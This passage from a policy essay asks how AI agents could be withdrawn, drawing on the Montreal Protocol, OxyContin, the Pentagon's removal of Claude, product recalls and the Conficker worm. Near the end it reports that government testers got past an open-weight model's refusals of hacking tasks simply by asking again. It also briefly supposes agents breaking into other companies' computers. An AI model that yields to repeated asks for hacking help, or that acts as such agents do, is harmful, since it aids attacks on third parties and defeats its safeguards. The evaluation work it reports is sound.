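The treaty mainly controls production and trade. It did little about CFCs already inside refrigerators, air conditioners and building foam, which leak out slowly or escape when someone scraps the equipment. Experts call these stocks "banks". Developed countries stopped making CFCs three decades ago, but the Multilateral Fund is only now helping 127 developing countries to inventory their banks and plan how to collect the contents, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

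The treaty also leaves out feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories convert into other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent of these would escape and that production would fall. Instead, feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's report on the same research, *Repair delayed* (2026). The team projects that 3.6 per cent will escape and that this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Down To Earth puts the delayed recovery at about 2073. That date must use a different measure from the 2040 estimate above, probably the amount of chlorine and bromine in the air instead of ozone itself.

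*A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026) quotes Susan Solomon, one of the researchers, as saying that production has "pretty much ceased around the world except for this one use". The exemption for that use made sense on the figures available in 1987, but it had no expiry date and did not tighten automatically when those figures turned out to be wrong.

#### The illegal CFC-11

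In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was making CFC-11 again. Countries had been reporting almost no production since 2010, but from 2012 the concentration in the air fell only half as fast as before. The team calculated that emissions had risen by about 25 per cent, or 13,000 tonnes a year.

Old foam and equipment might have been leaking CFC-11 faster than expected, so the researchers looked for other evidence. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, high CFC-11 readings coincided with other industrial gases in a pattern that suggested a source in eastern Asia.

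The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese companies that made insulating foam. Eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a second scientific team, led by Matthew Rigby, combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind models. The team traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities had started inspections and closures by then, and later measurements showed that global emissions had dropped back by 2019.

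This detection was impressive, although it came about five years after the increase began. It worked because CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, which anyone can sample. It also required monitoring stations downwind of the source, and much of the world still lacks such stations. At their November 2026 meeting, members discussed adding stations and new tools against illegal trade but could not agree on either.

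Unlike CFC-11, unauthorised AI agents can't be detected by sampling the air. A better comparison for an agent ban would be a version of the CFC-11 case in which investigators had only the factories' own reports, which had shown close to zero production since 2010.

### A substitute with its own harm

The first replacements for CFCs were often hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still damage ozone, but much less. Developed countries must phase them out by 2030 and developing countries by 2040, according to Perfil's *Qué es el Protocolo de Montreal*. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) came next. They contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but many trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

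By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, largely because of the phase-out. That October, members agreed in Kigali to bring HFCs under the treaty as well. The Kigali Amendment, which 175 of the 198 members have ratified, requires cuts of 80 to 85 per cent, with final deadlines from 2036 to 2047 depending on the group of countries. The Ozone Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

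CFCs warm the climate even more strongly than HFCs, so the warming from HFCs was not a reason to keep CFCs. Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows Ozone Layer Recovery Effort 'Sets a Precedent'* quotes the 2022 assessment's estimate that cutting ozone-depleting substances will avoid about 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with an extreme scenario of uncontrolled growth. The problem with HFCs arose because officials had judged replacements mainly on ozone depletion, the harm they were trying to end. The treaty's regular reviews and the power to add chemicals made a correction possible, but it came almost 30 years after the original agreement.

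### OxyContin and a withdrawal that left demand in place

CFC users had little attachment to CFCs. A family wanted cold food, and a refrigerator with a different gas kept it just as cold. Substitution can be harder when people want the withdrawn product itself. After Purdue reformulated OxyContin in 2010 to deter abuse, some people who had misused the original version switched to heroin.

Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin in the United States in 1996. Each tablet held a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and released it over about twelve hours. People could crush the tablet and snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced the tablet with a version that is hard to crush and turns into a gel in water. Pain patients could keep taking the drug as before, but people who depended on the crushable tablets lost their supply, and many had no treatment available.

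The new tablet did reduce misuse of OxyContin. In a study published in 2012, Theodore Cicero and his colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 36 to 13 per cent in less than two years. When the researchers interviewed about a hundred people who had used both versions, two-thirds said they had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

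Annual heroin deaths in the United States rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 13,000 in 2015. Two groups of economists studied how much of this rise was due to the new tablet. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula (2018) found that in states where more people had misused OxyContin before 2010, misuse fell further afterwards and heroin deaths rose faster. They estimated that the reformulation could explain up to 80 per cent of the increase in heroin deaths over the following years. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) found that heroin deaths started to climb in the month after the change, and climbed most where heroin and prescription opioids had both been easy to get. They estimated that total opioid deaths did not fall, because a heroin death replaced each death that the new tablet prevented.

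Wilson Compton, Christopher Jones and Grant Baldwin disputed this in 2016, arguing that heroin use had started rising before 2010 and that cheap, plentiful heroin was the more likely cause. The state comparison partly answers this, since a nationwide fall in the price of heroin would not by itself have its largest effect in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. But dealers may well have moved to where the customers were, and illicit fentanyl was spreading in the same period. The evidence that some people switched, and that some died as a result, seems strong, but the 80 per cent figure is much less certain.

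This suggests that Purdue and its regulators should have expected users to move to heroin and had treatment ready in August 2010. It also shows why the number of people misusing OxyContin was a poor measure of success. It does not show that Purdue should have kept the old tablet, which was also killing people and which new users were still starting to take.

### Three substitutes for an agent

Most operators of AI agents are probably more like the refrigerator owner than the opioid user. The bakery chain wants flour in its shops on Thursday and has no reason to care what places the order. Whether it can do without its agent depends on what else can do the work and how soon. The times below are estimates, because nobody has yet withdrawn agents on a scale that would test them.

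| Substitute | What it can take over | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's agent | Nearly everything | Hours if the operator has already tested it, weeks if not | No help if the problem lies with agents in general |
| Human labour | Whatever people did before, in smaller volumes | A day if staff are in practice, months if the operator must recruit | Cost, and work that needs a response in seconds |
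| A predictor, with people acting on its advice | Forecasting, comparing and checking | Days for a simple version | People may approve its advice without reading it |

#### Another supplier's agent

Switching suppliers is the easiest option when a single model or company is the problem, and both Fable 5's users and the Pentagon had other suppliers available. Shared standards for connecting models to tools make the switch faster. But the new agent may handle the same instructions differently, and notes that the old one built up over a year may not transfer. An operator would want to test the replacement on past orders before giving it the payment card.

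The new agent may also have the old one's fault. If the first agent misread pallets as sacks because the supplier's catalogue was confusing, a second may do the same. This is a small version of the HFC problem, and the remedy is to test the replacement for other harms as well as the one that prompted the change.

#### Human labour

People can take back most of the work that agents took over, as long as they still know how to do it. Suppose the bakery chain needs 300 order lines a day, and a buyer needs six minutes to check stock, compare prices and place each one (these figures are invented). That is 30 hours of work a day, enough for four people working 7.5-hour shifts. The chain used to manage with two buyers because it had fewer shops and compared prices less often, but the agent has since made a more demanding way of working normal.

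Some of that extra work could stop. The shops could manage if the chain compared flour prices once a week, much as some electronics firms stopped cleaning their circuit boards. An operator planning for withdrawal should therefore ask which of its agent's tasks anyone would miss.

One bakery chain can hire buyers easily enough. Hiring would be much harder if every company that had replaced its buyers with agents wanted them back in the same month, because experienced buyers would be scarce and training new ones takes time. For a few jobs, such as blocking an intruder who moves through a network in seconds, no number of staff would be fast enough.

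#### A predictor with people acting on its advice

Suppose a non-agentic predictor's forecasts cut the buyer's time per order line from six minutes to a minute and a half. The 300 lines then take seven and a half hours, so one buyer can do the work of four. The predictor could also estimate the probability that an order is a mistake, which might have caught the mistaken pallet order.

A simple version could be ready within days, because an operator can make one by removing an existing model's access to tools and accounts. Such a model may give poorly calibrated probabilities, and it would lack the safety properties that Bengio and his co-authors want from Scientist AI, which nobody has fully built. These shortcomings may not matter much for forecasting demand for flour, but they would matter for advice on operating a power grid.

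The saving depends on how carefully people check. At 15 seconds a line, the buyer would finish in an hour and a quarter, but at that speed would approve almost everything without reading it. The company would in effect have rebuilt its agent, with an employee in place of the scaffolding. Operators could guard against this by adding a few wrong suggestions each week and counting how many the buyer catches.

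If governments ever withdraw agents as a class, this arrangement looks like the most promising replacement for office work, because it keeps much of the speed and requires fewer people. It would still take time to introduce, a problem the Montreal Protocol handled by scheduling cuts, giving the countries least able to adapt more time and money, and exempting uses that had no workable substitute. A schedule for agents could lower the limit on payments they may make without approval each year, and give small operators longer to comply. Given what happened with feedstocks, exemptions should expire unless someone renews them. A schedule also allows harm to continue while the cuts take effect. This was bearable with CFCs, but it would make a schedule a poor response to agents that were already breaking into other companies' computers.

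### Could withdrawal push people to unsupervised agents?

Providers supervise the agents they host to some extent, but an operator can run an open-weight model on its own computers without that supervision. If governments or companies withdrew only the supervised agents, some users might switch to unsupervised ones, as some OxyContin users switched to heroin.

This is an inference from the OxyContin case. No study has shown it happening with AI agents, and the effect would probably be weaker. Companies don't suffer physical withdrawal. They have insurers, auditors and reputations, and many would rather hire a buyer than run a prohibited system. Setting up an open-weight agent also takes some skill. The risk is probably greatest among small operators who have cut their staff and people who already disliked the supervision.

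A simple calculation shows when the move would make things worse. Let *a* be the yearly rate of serious incidents per supervised agent, *b* the higher rate per unsupervised agent, and *s* the share of users who switch from one to the other. If everyone else changes to something harmless, withdrawal increases the total number of incidents when

s > a / b

If unsupervised agents cause six times as many incidents, total incidents rise once more than about 17 per cent of users switch to them. If they cause twice as many, the total rises only once more than half of users switch. Evans and his co-authors found that the opioid deaths prevented and the deaths added roughly cancelled out, which would put that case at the threshold.

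Nobody knows *b* for agents, because incidents on private computers are seldom counted. The share of users who switch is easier to study. Researchers could check whether downloads of open-weight models rose during the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable. But Opus 4.8 was still available, so any rise would probably understate how many users would switch if every hosted agent were withdrawn at once.

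## Removing a system that organisations depend on

Even when a good substitute exists, an organisation has to move its work across, and the move gets harder the longer it waits. In its first week, the bakery chain could have dropped its ordering agent by blocking one payment card. Three years later the agent may also supply data to the accounts, the delivery rota and the cafés' invoices, and someone has to disconnect it from each. The US Department of Defense made such a move on a large scale in 2026, when it stopped using Anthropic's Claude. It had allowed six months, and the move took a little over seven.

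### How lock-in builds up

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But everyone also gains when earlier adopters have chosen the same technology, perhaps because its makers have improved it or more people know how to use it. Economists call this increasing returns. For someone who prefers B, the two options are worth

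A: a + r·n(A)

B: b + r·n(B)

where b is greater than a, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, and r is the gain from each of them. This person will choose A anyway once

n(A) − n(B) > (b − a) / r

From then on both kinds of adopter choose A, so its lead can only grow. Chance largely decides which technology reaches that point first, and that technology may be the worse of the two.

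Suppose, using invented figures, that a new bakery values ordering by staff at €10,000 a year and ordering by agent at €6,000, and that each firm already using a method adds €1,000 to its value. Once firms using agents outnumber those using staff by more than four, the bakery chooses an agent, even though it would otherwise prefer staff. A government that wanted it to use staff would have to offer more than €6,000 a year if agents led by ten firms, and more than €46,000 if they led by fifty. Arthur called such a market inflexible because a subsidy of any fixed size eventually becomes too small to change the choice.

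Adopters in Arthur's model choose once and never switch, so the model is better at explaining why newcomers keep joining than why existing users find it hard to leave. Much of the cost of leaving comes from connections inside the organisation. Suppose leaving costs the bakery chain €500 to retrain each user, €4,000 to reconnect each system, and €1,000 to retest each pair of systems that exchange data through the agent.

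| | Users | Connected systems | Pairs to retest | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 3 | 3 | €16,000 |
| Third year | 20 | 12 | 66 | €124,000 |

The number of systems has quadrupled, but there are 22 times as many pairs to retest. This is the worst case because it assumes that every system connects to every other, which is true at few companies.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that people seldom stay stuck with an inferior technology for long, because anyone who would profit from a better one has a reason to organise the switch. This is a fair criticism of the claim that markets often pick the wrong winner. It applies less to a withdrawal that a government orders for safety or political reasons, because users may think the technology they are losing is the best available.

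### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, mostly through other companies' platforms. One was Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon to organise intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Claude's developer, Anthropic, to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

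On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reproduces both announcements.

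Civilian agencies acted within days of the president's order to stop using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

Anthropic could not have switched off the military's models the way it switched off Fable 5 in June. Nobody in the case disputed that once the department or a contractor had deployed a model, the company could not access it, alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon therefore had to find and end each use. During the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with this.

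#### A deadline that moved twice

In a memo dated 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), she told them to prioritise systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Starting with these systems makes sense for anyone who fears sabotage, but a hurried replacement could also do the most damage there. Contractors had to certify by the same deadline that they had complied.

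CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that only Davies could grant exemptions. A unit seeking one had to show that the work was critical to its mission and that it had "no viable alternative", and submit a plan for limiting the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests", because most suppliers would find it very hard to certify that nothing of Anthropic's remained in their supply chains.

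Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The two memos were almost identical, but the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

#### Why the work was slow

New software needs security approval before it can run on classified or military networks. In a Reuters report carried by Military Times, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that recertifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. At that rate the Pentagon would not have finished before the spring of 2027. Recertification was evidently faster for most systems, so either officials shortened the process or the estimate applied only to the hardest cases.

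Maven contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software around another model. Developers at the Pentagon risked losing agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Staff in some offices went back to querying data by hand in programs such as Excel.

Many users also didn't want to switch. One contractor said the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had only just got people comfortable using AI. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues as "slow-rolling" the replacement, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline.

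It was a reasonable bet. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, his under secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". In August a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful. The Pentagon had relied on a second designation under a different law, and an appeals court upheld that one on 25 September by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anyone who removed Claude quickly risked having to restore it, and contractors had to decide whether to remove it completely or keep it easy to restore.

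The order became even harder to carry out when the United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, because the military was using Claude in the war.

#### Conflicting accounts of Maven

In August, Michael said that the department had deleted over 90 per cent of Anthropic's software, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. On 10 September he told reporters that "about 90%" had moved, including all of the Maven and Palantir work, which had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain whether the percentages counted systems, users or amounts of work, and the two statements may have used different measures. If they used the same one, the department made little progress between August and 10 September, perhaps because the hardest cases were left.

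On 5 October, 220 days after the original order, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter said the department had still been using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account.

Both accounts could be partly true. The BBC's sources did not say exactly when Claude was last used inside Maven, so Palantir may have moved its main workflows early while other parts of the department kept using Claude. Neither side is neutral, since Michael wanted the migration to look smooth and some of the sources were contractors who work on AI for the Pentagon. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, said the delay showed that such systems are "not just plug and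 play". She thought Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it difficult to remove quickly.

The October statement may also have been too broad. On 20 November an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as answering, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", which does not rule out other uses.

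#### A change of supplier

Other AI models took over most of Claude's work. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Nobody has published measurements comparing the models. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but a contractor in the Reuters report complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers.

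The case is therefore evidence about changing suppliers, which took seven months even though at least eight other companies were willing to step in. Its only evidence about working without AI comes from the few offices that went back to Excel.

### Huawei and ZTE equipment

The US and UK governments consider equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE a security risk, and have spent much longer removing it from telephone networks. In the United States, many of the affected companies were small rural carriers that had bought the equipment because it was cheap. A 2020 law set up a fund to reimburse smaller carriers for replacing it.

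The carriers first estimated the cost of replacing the equipment at about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission approved claims of $4.98 billion, partly because Congress had opened the fund to larger companies. The commission could pay only about 40 per cent of each claim. Carriers were supposed to finish within a year of their first payment, but many needed extensions because they could not afford the rest. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four years after passing the original law, when many carriers still had equipment to replace.

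The UK government announced in July 2020 that operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The government set an earlier deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the core, the central part of a network that routes calls and data, and then moved that deadline from January to December 2023. BT still missed it for some of its 2G and 3G services. Operators had little ZTE equipment to remove, because the National Cyber Security Centre had warned them against it in 2018.

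Connections between systems made removing Huawei's equipment more expensive. Early 5G equipment worked through the 4G equipment on the same masts, and both usually had to come from the same supplier, so operators that removed Huawei's 5G equipment often had to replace its 4G equipment too.

The Pentagon finished much sooner than either telecoms programme is likely to. It could install a new model without sending engineers up thousands of masts. But the UK's long schedule let operators replace much of the equipment when it was due for renewal anyway. Customers kept their phone service throughout because Nokia, Ericsson and other companies could supply substitutes.

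### Can people take the work back?

People who take work back from an AI system may have become worse at doing it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors, all experienced, then used the system for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

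The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the system's help become less attentive without it.

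The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even when they used AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had found before AI was introduced. Such systems usually raise detection, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients probably explains at least part of the fall. The doctors also kept using AI on other days, and nobody tested whether their detection rate would have recovered if AI had been removed permanently.

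OpenAI suddenly blocked Italian users from ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, after the country's data protection authority acted against the service at the end of March. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the output of about 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It reported that Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

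Their later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and reached different results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones got less routine work done. Because the result changed so much with a larger sample, it is weak evidence that programmers could not cope. The ban was also an easy test, because ChatGPT was only four months old, other coding assistants were still available, and some Italians bypassed the block.

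By 2026 programmers had become much more reluctant to give up AI. METR pays experienced open-source developers to do their own tasks and randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reported that some developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

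These developers were reluctant to work without AI but still able to, since they completed the tasks on which METR did not allow it. METR estimated that AI cut the time a task took by 18 per cent for developers who had been in its earlier study and by 4 per cent for new recruits, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. It thought the true benefit was probably larger, because developers had held back the tasks on which AI would help most. Reluctance may be a serious problem for an employer even if skills are intact, since programmers who dislike working without AI can look for a job that allows it.

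### Keeping a way out

Several precautions could make an agent easier to remove later, although most of the evidence for them comes from other technologies. The easiest is to list the people and systems that depend on the agent. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault, who works on agents at the technology company Concentrix, recommends that a company review an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it, to learn who uses it and which other agents rely on it. Nobody seems to have tested this advice, and a 60-day review would miss work that the agent does once a year, such as closing the accounts. The first count of dependencies may also be far too low, as the American carriers' early estimate was.

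Switching a system off on purpose can reveal dependencies that people have forgotten. Google did this with Chubby, an internal service so reliable that engineers had begun to assume it would never fail. According to *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, the company deliberately took Chubby down in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised. This exposed new dependencies soon after engineers added them, when they were still easy to fix. An organisation could test its dependence on an AI agent in the same way, by switching the agent off on a quiet day.

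Staff can use such a day to practise doing the work themselves. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems turned off. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out what to do next. A study of 16 pilots can't settle how quickly such skills fade, but it does suggest that the bakery's staff should practise deciding how much flour to buy and from whom, as well as filling in the order form.

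In March 2019, ransomware locked the computers of the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, forcing it to return to manual work without warning. Many plants kept running, partly because older employees remembered the paper system and some retired ones came back to help. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars. After twenty years of using agents, a company may have no current or former employees who remember how to work without them, so written procedures and regular practice become more important as experienced staff leave.

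Organisations can also keep a second supplier ready. Michael called the Pentagon's sole reliance on one model a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". A contract with a second company is not enough if every system still needs rebuilding and recertifying. The bakery could send a tenth of its orders through another supplier's agent, which would add a monthly cost but show whether the connections worked.

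Operators also need to keep track of the passwords and access keys they give to agents. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket advises giving each agent its own key, so that staff can cancel one without disturbing the others. The specialists IT Brew interviewed disagreed about what to do next. Bourgault would deactivate the agent but archive its prompts and guardrails so that the company could restore it quickly, while Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight described cleaning up almost as if the agent had never existed. Bourgault's approach suits an operator that is testing a replacement and may need to go back. If the agent misbehaved, the operator should keep its records for investigators, but cancel every key and store the archive where nobody can restart the agent by accident.

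## Recalling copies held by many operators

A company that retires its own agent can cancel the keys and lock up the archive because it knows where both are. Once thousands of separate operators hold copies, nobody knows where they all are. Someone then has to organise a recall, and much of the work is finding the holders. It also matters whether the copies multiply in the meantime, as crops and computer worms do but car parts don't.

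### Takata's airbags

The Japanese company Takata supplied airbags to many of the world's carmakers. Its inflators used a propellant that could break down over years of heat and humidity. In a crash, a damaged inflator could burst and throw metal fragments at the driver. Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022) reports a recall of more than 67 million inflators in the United States and more than 100 million worldwide.

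The Takata airbag recall had a lot in its favour. Every car has its own identification number, owners have to register their cars, the repair is free, and hardly anyone wants to keep a dangerous airbag. Even so, recalls of older cars usually stall once about 60 per cent have been repaired, according to the recall's independent monitor (Buretta, 2020). The monitor's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* reported that beyond this point the registration data was wrong for about half of the cars still unrepaired. Old cars change hands often and their owners move house, so 20 to 30 per cent of those ownership records changed within a year. Carmakers also began using information from repair shops, insurers and utility bills. When the registration data had failed, canvassers using this information found the right owner up to 45 per cent of the time.

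By December 2020 the completion rate was 79 per cent for the cars that had generally been under recall longest. Buretta had overseen the programme he was describing, but the rate was well above that of other recalls of similarly old cars.

Persistent recall efforts worked best for the most dangerous vehicles. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reported that the repair rate for Ford Rangers under a do-not-drive warning rose from 6 to 82 per cent in ten months of 2018, and that the rate for the riskiest Hondas reached 96 per cent. To make repairs easier, carmakers also offered free towing, mobile repairs and loan cars, according to NHTSA's *Ford, Mazda Issue “Do Not Drive” Warnings for More Than 457,000 Vehicles*. Some owners still never responded. Honda tried more than 300 times to reach the owner of a 2002 Accord, but nobody brought the car in, and its airbag later ruptured in a fatal crash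 in Kentucky.

In February 2026, more than 5 million vehicles in the United States still had the defective airbags, according to figures from the vehicle-history company CARFAX in Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026). Dealership Guy reported another CARFAX count of 4.8 million, or about 12 per cent of the more than 40 million vehicles recalled. The inflators have killed 28 people in the country. The remaining cars will eventually be scrapped, including those whose owners nobody can find.

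### StarLink maize

StarLink was a genetically modified maize that produced its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9C. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved it for animal feed and industrial uses but not for people, because it was unclear whether the protein could cause allergies. In 2000, tests found StarLink in taco shells. Its maker, Aventis, cancelled the registration that year, and companies recalled hundreds of food products. The EPA later wrote that no scientific evidence linked StarLink to allergic reactions (EPA, 2007).

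StarLink made up only about 0.5 per cent of that year's American maize crop but may have affected as much as half of the harvest, according to a bulletin from CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's agriculture college. The bulletin doesn't explain the difference. Mixing probably accounts for much of it, since growers, shippers and processors handled StarLink together with food maize, as was normal for different varieties. Suppose that one farm in 200 grew StarLink and that each grain store pooled the harvest of 140 farms (an invented number). The chance that a store received no StarLink would be 0.995 to the power of 140, or about 50 per cent, so about half of the stores would hold at least a trace.

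Farmers stopped planting StarLink maize after 2000, but mills kept testing for it for years. In 2006, more than 99.99 per cent of 412 million bushels tested negative, according to an EPA notice that SeedQuest (2007) reproduced. The official advice to test ended only in April 2008, more than seven years after the maize had left the market, when the FDA withdrew its *Guidance for Industry on the Food and Drug Administration Recommendations for Sampling*.

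The StarLink recall still succeeded, even though maize reproduces. Most American farmers buy new hybrid maize seed every year, so a few seed companies controlled whether there would be another generation. Nobody was trying to keep StarLink in the food supply either. According to a Pew Charitable Trusts case study, government and industry agreed that they had to regain control of it, if only to protect confidence in American grain.

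### The Conficker worm

The people behind Conficker, by contrast, wanted it to spread. Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in late 2008, infected computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already released a fix for, and joined millions of them into a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals can control remotely.

Machines infected with the Conficker worm looked for instructions at a list of internet addresses that changed every day. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked out the lists in advance, then registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. Machines that contacted the registered addresses reached a sinkhole, a server under the defenders' control. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) covers nearly a year of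 this effort, which became much harder when the worm's creators released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day.

This largely worked as a way to halt the botnet, and the attackers abandoned it. Removing the worm from people's computers was much less successful. Around April 2010, well over 6 million machines were still infected, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*. *Post-mortem of a Zombie* reports in its abstract that nearly a million were still infected six years after the sinkhole began. If the two counts are comparable, the number of infected machines halved about every two years.

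Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found no evidence that the leading centres had made a difference. A country's level of technological development and its use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation. The researchers called this "somewhat surprising, and disappointing" (quoted in The Register, 2015). About 284,000 of the machines also carried software from another defunct botnet, which suggests that nobody was looking after them. Most of the owners had probably never noticed anything wrong, whereas Takata's customers had received a letter.

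### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights and then discovers that the model has a dangerous ability is in a worse position than Takata or Aventis, because anyone who has the weight files can post them elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Every copy works as well as the original and never wears out.

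Users also often alter their copies of open-weight models. They train them further on their own data, compress them to fit smaller computers, or merge them with other models. The closest thing a file has to a serial number is its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, and changing a single parameter produces a completely different hash. An altered model may therefore keep the dangerous ability without matching the original's hash. Researchers can sometimes tell that two models are related by comparing their parameters or answers, but they need access to both models.

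A library that distributes models may count how many times people download one, but it can't track the copies they make afterwards. A national recall order would reach only some of the holders. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which an American order might not bind, and a Chinese order would not apply to copies stored in Brazil.

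A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these options are "lost permanently" once the weights are published. Safeguards built into the model itself don't help much. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

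The share of copies recovered is also a poor guide to safety here. Each defective inflator endangers the people in one car, so repairing 88 per cent of the cars removes most of the danger. But even if a recall destroyed 88 per cent of the copies of a dangerous model, anyone with a remaining copy could put it back online the same day.

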